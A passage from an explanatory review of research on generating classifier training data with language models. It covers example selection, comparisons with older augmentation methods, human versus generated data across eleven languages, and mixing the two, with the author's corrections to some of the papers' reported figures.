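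One cause may be that the researchers calculated the taboo words for a whole label, so some had nothing to do with a particular seed. A ban on "construction" hardly affects a request for the fastest way home. The other two words on that list, "arrive" and "house", could do some harm because they are natural substitutes for "get" and "home" in the seed. A model that must avoid them may use "residence" or "dwelling", which adds to the word count but does little to help the classifier recognize what people type.

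The researchers suggest that hints work through in-context learning, a language model's ability to adapt to examples in its prompt without further training. The results fit this explanation, but the choice of examples also matters, since outliers made better hints than random paraphrases did. Outliers may help because they show how much a paraphrase can differ from the seed while keeping its meaning.

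Whatever the cause, the benefit was small. The researchers put the gain from hints at 0.2 to 4 points, depending on the model and dataset. They call the practical value of all three methods questionable because each requires extra computation and longer prompts.

### Which examples should go in the prompt?

Developers usually have some real labelled sentences that they could use as examples instead of the model's own paraphrases. In *Use Random Selection for Now*, Cegin, Pecher and colleagues (2025) tested whether choosing these examples carefully helps, comparing eight selection strategies with random examples and with no examples.

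Two strategies picked the real sentences most or least similar to the seed. Five others required training a classifier for a while to see how it handled each sentence. "Forgotten" sentences are ones the classifier sorted correctly at one point and incorrectly later. "Easy" and "hard" sentences are ones for which it had high or low confidence in the correct label. Another strategy drew at random from all sentences with above-average confidence. In the last strategy, which resembled hints, the language model first generated a pool of sentences, and the most unusual became the examples.

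The researchers used three small language models with downloadable weights (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B) and eight datasets, with 20 seeds per label. The models either paraphrased the seeds or wrote entirely new sentences for a label. The researchers tested the downstream classifier, a relative of BERT called RoBERTa, on in-distribution data (from the same dataset as its training examples) and on out-of-distribution data. For example, they used a classifier trained on tweets to predict the sentiment of Yelp reviews.

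Eight datasets, three language models and three random draws of seeds made 72 cases. The table counts how often each option came first.

| Examples in the prompt | First on in-distribution data | First on out-of-distribution data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 7 |
| Random | 16 | 3 |
| Most similar to the seed | 4 | 4 |
| Least similar to the seed | 2 | 6 |
| Most often forgotten | 5 | 7 |
| Least often forgotten | 9 | 6 |
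| Hard | 6 | 6 |
| Easy | 7 | 2 |
| Above-average confidence | 11 | 8 |
| Unusual generated sentences (like hints) | 10 | 23 |

These totals are sums of the paper's figures for the individual datasets, because two of its printed totals are wrong. The paper lists 8 first places for random selection on out-of-distribution data and 6 for the least similar examples on in-distribution data, but the individual figures add up to 3 and 2. Each column adds up to 72 only with the corrected totals.

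If all ten options were equally good, each would come first about seven times. On in-distribution data, random selection came first 16 times, and its closest rival was also a random draw, but from half of the sentences. On out-of-distribution data, the hints-like strategy was well ahead with 23 first places, and the correction makes its lead over random selection larger than the paper states. But it was significantly better than the stronger of the two simple options in only 6 of those 23 cases. Counting first places also leaves out how badly a strategy does when it loses. Gains with one draw of seeds often disappeared with another, and the average benefit was close to zero or negative for most strategies.

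The hints-like strategy did particularly well on MNLI, a dataset in which the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another. Cegin and colleagues examined 100 generated sentences from this dataset and saw no difference in quality between those written with hints-like examples and those with random ones. The number of different three-word sequences was also nearly the same, 4,480 and 4,430. So lexical diversity did not explain which data trained the better classifier here either.

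The simpler choice between paraphrasing and writing new sentences was associated with a clearer difference. Paraphrasing gave the best result in 52 of the 72 in-distribution cases, while writing new sentences gave the best result in 43 of the 72 out-of-distribution cases. This fits the 2023 study, where neither human nor ChatGPT paraphrases of a few seed sentences covered the other things that customers ask about.

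The ranking of the more elaborate strategies is also unstable. The preprint of *Use Random Selection for Now* (Cegin, Pecher and colleagues, 2024) reported results for 63 cases across seven datasets. On in-distribution data, random selection came first in 20 cases, followed by choosing the most similar examples with 16. The final version added a dataset and left out outlying results from some unstable training runs, and the most similar examples then came first in only 4 of 72 cases. In both versions, random selection led on in-distribution data, while the hints-like strategy led on out-of-distribution data, where it came first in 14 of the preprint's 63 cases.

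This is why the researchers recommend random selection by default. It takes almost no extra work, whereas the hints-like strategy needs an extra round of generation and five of the others need a partly trained classifier. None of the eight datasets involved customer requests, so applying this advice to intent classification is an extrapolation. A developer who expects real requests to differ a lot from the available examples has some reason to also try the hints-like strategy and compare the two on a small set of real requests.

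## When is generated training data worth its cost, and how close does it come to human data?

Paying for paraphrases from a language model makes most sense when a developer has only about 5 to 20 real sentences per label. With more than that, older automatic methods often produce equally good classifiers for a fraction of the price. Human data beats generated data in most comparisons, and its lead tends to grow with the size of the training set.

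### Language models against cheaper methods

Long before ChatGPT, developers could automatically create variations of training sentences. Back-translation translates a sentence into another language and back, which changes some of the wording. Contextual word insertion adds blanks at random points in a sentence and uses a small model such as BERT to fill them, so "show my balance" might become "please show my current balance".

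Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky (2024), in *LLMs vs Established Text Augmentation Techniques for Classification*, measured what a developer gains by using a language model instead of an established augmentation technique. The study, presented in 2025 at the computational linguistics conference NAACL, covers three operations: paraphrasing a seed, inserting words and swapping words. Each had a conventional version and one in which GPT-3.5 or Llama-3-8B followed a prompt.

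The researchers used six English datasets of customer requests, news and reviews. They varied the number of seeds from 5 to 100 per label and the number of new sentences from 1 to 15 per seed. They trained BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) as classifiers on each resulting training set. They trained each classifier with both full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's weights, and QLoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights on a compressed copy of the model. Including repetitions, they ran 267,300 fine-tunings.

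Paraphrasing was usually the best language-model method, and word insertion the best conventional one. Back-translation did worse, probably because about 80% of its output was duplicates. The table gives the approximate cost of producing 15 new sentences for each of 100 seeds per label.

| Method | Time | Cost | CO₂ emitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model paraphrasing | 70 min | $5 | 0.13 kg |
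| Back-translation | 47 min | $3 | 0.09 kg |
| Contextual word insertion | 40 min | $0.30 | 0.047 kg |

Paraphrasing costs about 16 times as much as word insertion, but the difference is only $4.70, enough to buy 94 paraphrases from crowdworkers in 2020. A developer with 5 seeds per label instead of 100 would need one twentieth as many paraphrases, which would cost about 25 cents. The price therefore hardly matters for a single classifier, and the case for word insertion depends mostly on whether it is as accurate.

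With full fine-tuning, accuracy was 2–11% higher with paraphrasing than with word insertion at 5 to 20 seeds per label, and 0.5–4% higher at 30 or more. With QLoRA, the ranges were 3–17% and 1.5–6%. These are relative gains, so an 11% gain would raise an accuracy of 60% to 66.6%. The ranges seem to describe only the cases where paraphrasing did better.

Often neither method was significantly better. The paper's table overstates how often this happened, because the researchers evidently counted each tie twice. All 36 printed tie counts are even, and halving them makes the results for four of the datasets add up to 42 for every classifier and training method. That is the expected total for seven seed counts, three random draws and two language models (7 × 3 × 2). Halving also makes the totals consistent for the other two datasets, which had fewer seed counts. The table below adds up the results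 for all six datasets, with the ties halved.

| Classifier and training | Paraphrasing better | No significant difference | Word insertion better |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, full | 51 | 152 | 25 |
| BERT, full | 101 | 119 | 8 |
| DistilBERT, full | 90 | 128 | 10 |
| RoBERTa, QLoRA | 49 | 107 | 72 |
| BERT, QLoRA | 70 | 95 | 63 |
| DistilBERT, QLoRA | 100 | 73 | 55 |

Ties make up 58% of the comparisons with full fine-tuning but only 40% with QLoRA. Overall they make up 49%, not the 66% calculated from the printed figures. The paper's main conclusion still holds after this correction, because word insertion did as well as paraphrasing or better in two thirds of all comparisons. RoBERTa, the most accurate of the three classifiers in about 80% of cases, gained less from paraphrasing than the other two did.

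### Rewording old sentences or writing new ones

Earlier studies had disagreed about whether language models beat the older methods. In *Is ChatGPT the Ultimate Data Augmentation Algorithm?* (2023), Piedboeuf and Langlais found that GPT-3.5's paraphrases improved classifiers, but not significantly more than the older methods did. Ubani, Polat and Nielsen reported in *ZeroShotDataAug* (2023) that text from ChatGPT outperformed the most popular older methods. Cegin and colleagues suggest that differences in classifiers and in the amount of data may explain why their own results favoured paraphrasing more than Piedboeuf and Langlais's did.

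The kind of text probably matters too. Piedboeuf and Langlais had tested paraphrases of existing sentences, whereas Ubani and colleagues asked ChatGPT for new sentences without showing it any examples. Piedboeuf and Langlais then compared the two approaches directly in *On Evaluation Protocols for Data Augmentation in a Limited Data Scenario* (2024). Before adding any data, they trained BERT for longer than earlier studies had and tuned its settings more carefully. The older methods and GPT-3.5 paraphrases then brought almost no benefit, and copying the training sentences worked about as well.

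Their results on Snips, the collection of requests such as playing music, show the difference. The researchers averaged F1 scores over the labels, with 100 as the maximum. For each label, the F1 score combines the share of sentences given the label that really have it with the share of sentences having the label that were given it.

| Training data for BERT | F1 on Snips |
|---|---|
| About 20 real sentences | 80.4 |
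| The same, plus copies of them | 83.4 |
| The same, plus GPT-3.5 paraphrases | 84.7 |
| The same, plus new sentences by GPT-3.5 | 89.6 |
| The same, plus more real sentences | 94.9 |

GPT-3.5 was given three real examples of a label before it wrote the new sentences in the fourth row. These generated sentences produced more than half the improvement that additional real sentences did. For detecting irony in tweets, however, generated sentences usually lowered the score, because ChatGPT had trouble producing irony and writing in the style of a tweet.

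A developer should therefore try longer training before paying for new text. The finding also means that some of the benefit other studies credit to augmentation may come from training the classifier for more steps. This problem affects the comparison between paraphrasing and word insertion less, since both enlarge the training set.

### Human and generated data in eleven languages

The studies above all used English. To test other languages, KInIT researchers worked with the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI). *A Rigorous Evaluation of LLM Data Generation Strategies for Low-Resource Languages* (Anikina, Cegin and colleagues, 2025) compared human and generated data in eleven languages, including English, German, Swahili, Telugu and Welsh.

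The researchers used four open models, two from Google's Gemma-3 family and two from Meta's Llama-3 family. Each model wrote 100 sentences per label for three tasks: recognizing intents, sorting sentences by topic, and deciding whether a text is positive or negative. The researchers fine-tuned XLM-R, a multilingual model based on RoBERTa, on these sentences and compared it with XLM-R fine-tuned on 100 human-written sentences per label.

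They tried three ways of improving the generated text, alone and in combination:

- **Label descriptions:** The prompt included a summary of what the label covers, which Llama-3 70B had written from ten English examples.
- **Examples in the target language:** The prompt included ten real sentences with the label, for example in Welsh.
- **Self-revision:** The model reviewed its own sentences and rejected unsuitable ones, such as those that were ungrammatical, off the subject or in the wrong language.

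Combining target-language examples with self-revision gave the best average results on topics and sentiment. For intents, adding label descriptions to this combination improved the results slightly. The table shows the F1 scores for these combinations, averaged over the four models.

| Task | All languages, human | All languages, generated | English, human | English, generated | Welsh, human | Welsh, generated |
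|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | 92.8 | 87.7 | 95.3 | 93.0 | 91.5 | 77.2 |
| Topic | 84.0 | 74.1 | 90.0 | 79.4 | 77.0 | 66.2 |
| Sentiment | 78.3 | 71.6 | 81.0 | 77.2 | 58.8 | 54.4 |

Generated English text came within about two points of human text on intents, the kind of data that the KInIT group first studied, but the gap in Welsh was 14 points. On topics, the gap was nearly 11 points in both languages, so a lack of Welsh text in the models' training cannot fully explain these gaps. A topic label like "geography" covers far more subjects than a request to a voice assistant does, and 100 generated sentences may miss many of them.

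The English sentiment score of 77.2 is doubtful. For English, the prompts with "English examples" and "target-language examples" should be identical, but with self-revision the paper lists 67.6 for one and 77.2 for the other. Using 67.6 instead would lower the average for generated sentiment data by less than a point.

Generating training data also involved more waste in the weaker languages. Gemma-3 with 4 billion parameters rejected 65% of the Welsh sentences it wrote for the topic task, so it had to write almost three for each one it kept. The method still needed people, because the best prompts contained ten human-written sentences per label.

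More generated text did not close the gap with human data. In Azerbaijani and Welsh, the two languages for which the researchers varied the amount, performance levelled off at around 50 to 60 generated sentences per label, while additional human data generally kept improving it.

### Small models trained by a large one

A developer with access to a large language model could also have it classify the customers' requests directly. In *Better as Generators Than Classifiers*, Pecher, Cegin and colleagues (2026) tested whether having the large model write training data for a smaller one works better. They used the same eleven languages and three tasks, and added sarcasm detection in English.

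Llama-3 70B wrote 200 sentences per label, again using self-revision and ten human examples in the prompt. The researchers fine-tuned XLM-R on these sentences. They also used some as prompt examples for three smaller language models, and trained those models further on the generated sentences.

With about 50 generated sentences, the small models on average classified more accurately than Llama-3 70B itself. With all the generated sentences, their average lead was about 10 points. The lead was 13 to 18 points in languages with little available text, depending on how the small models used the sentences, and 5 to 11 points in English and German. Intent recognition benefited most, with gains of up to 40 points.

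Sentiment was the exception. Fine-tuning XLM-R on all 400 generated sentences only brought it close to Llama-3 70B in the low-resource languages and left it about five points behind in English and German. Judging whether a review is positive is a very common task, so large models have probably been trained on enough examples to do it well without fine-tuning.

The comparison somewhat favours the small models, because they learned from text based on ten human examples per label, while Llama-3 70B classified without seeing any examples. Some of their advantage may therefore come from those human sentences. A fairer comparison would have given Llama-3 70B the same examples in its prompt. The practical case for small models is still strong, since they are much cheaper to run on each request.

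Pecher and colleagues also repeated the training with human-labelled sentences. Up to about 100 samples, fine-tuning on human and on generated text gave similar accuracy. Beyond that, accuracy continued to rise with human data but soon levelled off with generated data. At 400 samples, human data was ahead by up to 10 points in the low- and medium-resource languages and by up to 5 in the high-resource ones. When the samples served only as examples in a prompt, the gap shrank to around 4 and 2 points respectively. Fine-tuning on human data also led to fewer runs that did worse than random guessing.

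The researchers attribute the levelling off to the lower diversity of generated text. They used no diversity incentives, which they suggest might help. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and even hints brought only small gains in the group's 2024 experiments. Lower diversity may also be only part of the explanation, since more diverse data is not always better training data.

### Mixing human and generated data

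Mixing generated and human text might give most of the benefit at a moderate price, if generated text is most useful in small amounts and human text keeps adding something new. The evidence for this comes mainly from tasks other than intent classification.

*A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* covers question answering and fact verification, in which a model decides whether a text supports a claim. The researchers kept the size of the training set fixed and gradually replaced human examples with ones generated by GPT-3.5. Replacing up to 90% usually reduced performance only slightly, but replacing the last 10% reduced it a lot. In training sets of 5,000 examples, including as few as 125 human ones reliably improved performance over purely generated data.

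They also estimated how many generated examples a human one is worth. First they fitted a curve to the performance y of models trained on x generated examples:

y = a₀ + a₁ log x

Then they added 200 human examples to a generated training set, measured the new performance y*, and used the curve to find the number of generated examples that would achieve the same result:

x* = exp((y* − a₀) / a₁)

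The difference between x* and the original number of generated examples is how many generated examples the 200 human ones were worth. On WANLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the median difference was about 16,900, or about 85 generated examples for each human one. The same calculation gives about 185 on FairytaleQA, 30 on ROPES and just over one on FEVER.

Crowdworkers cost 600 times as much as ChatGPT in 2023, and at that ratio buying more generated text would be cheaper in all four cases. If someone checks every generated sentence and the ratio falls to about 6 to 1, human examples become the better purchase in three of the four. This is only a rough guide, because the prices come from short paraphrases and the researchers advise against taking their estimates literally.

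*What Matters in LLM-generated Data* (2025) reports less encouraging results on mixing. Performance in question answering and story completion declined steadily as the generated share rose, and even a 10% share increased the error on test data. The researchers also started with a small amount of real data and kept adding generated text, which is closer to what a developer who already has human data would do. They found that less diverse generated text improved performance more, particularly for a model with one billion parameters.

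Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, compared human and generated data at equal budgets rather than equal numbers of examples. They trained chat models on preference data, pairs of answers with the better one marked, and estimated that a human-labelled pair costs $1.30 and a generated one between one and two cents. Generated data provided most of its benefit within a few hundred dollars, after which the gains levelled off. Models trained on human data became competitive at giving helpful answers only at $13,000, and they never caught up at summarizing.

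Splitting the $13,000 between human and generated data did not help. An AI judge preferred the summaries of one model, Llama-3.1-8B, to the reference summaries 72% of the time after training on generated data, 59% after training on human data and 52–56% after training on a mixture. But generated pairs are so much cheaper that, for the helpfulness task, spending 95% of the budget on human data still leaves enough to buy almost seven times as many generated pairs as human ones. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of adding a modest amount of generated text to a human dataset.

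The least favourable recent result for generated data comes from classification. In *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026) compared RoBERTa trained on human text with RoBERTa trained on the same amount of generated text. On SST-5, which sorts film reviews into five grades of sentiment, accuracy was 58.1% with human data and 38.3–43.0% with data from four open models. On out-of-distribution Yelp reviews, it was 57.1% with human data and 37.6–44.1% with generated data. Human data therefore led even when the training and test sentences came from different collections. Lago and colleagues did not test mixtures of human and generated text, and the models that generated the text were small (7 to 12 billion parameters).

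The mixture of human and generated paraphrases that the KInIT group recommended for intent classification in 2023 thus remains largely untested. No one appears to have repeated the group's experiments with the frontier models of late 2026 either. Banerjee and colleagues point out that a stronger generator could raise the level at which generated data stops helping. But a larger model may not help much by itself. In the eleven-language study by Anikina and colleagues, moving from the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 to the 70-billion-parameter version narrowed the average gap to human data only from 6.8 to 5.6 points.
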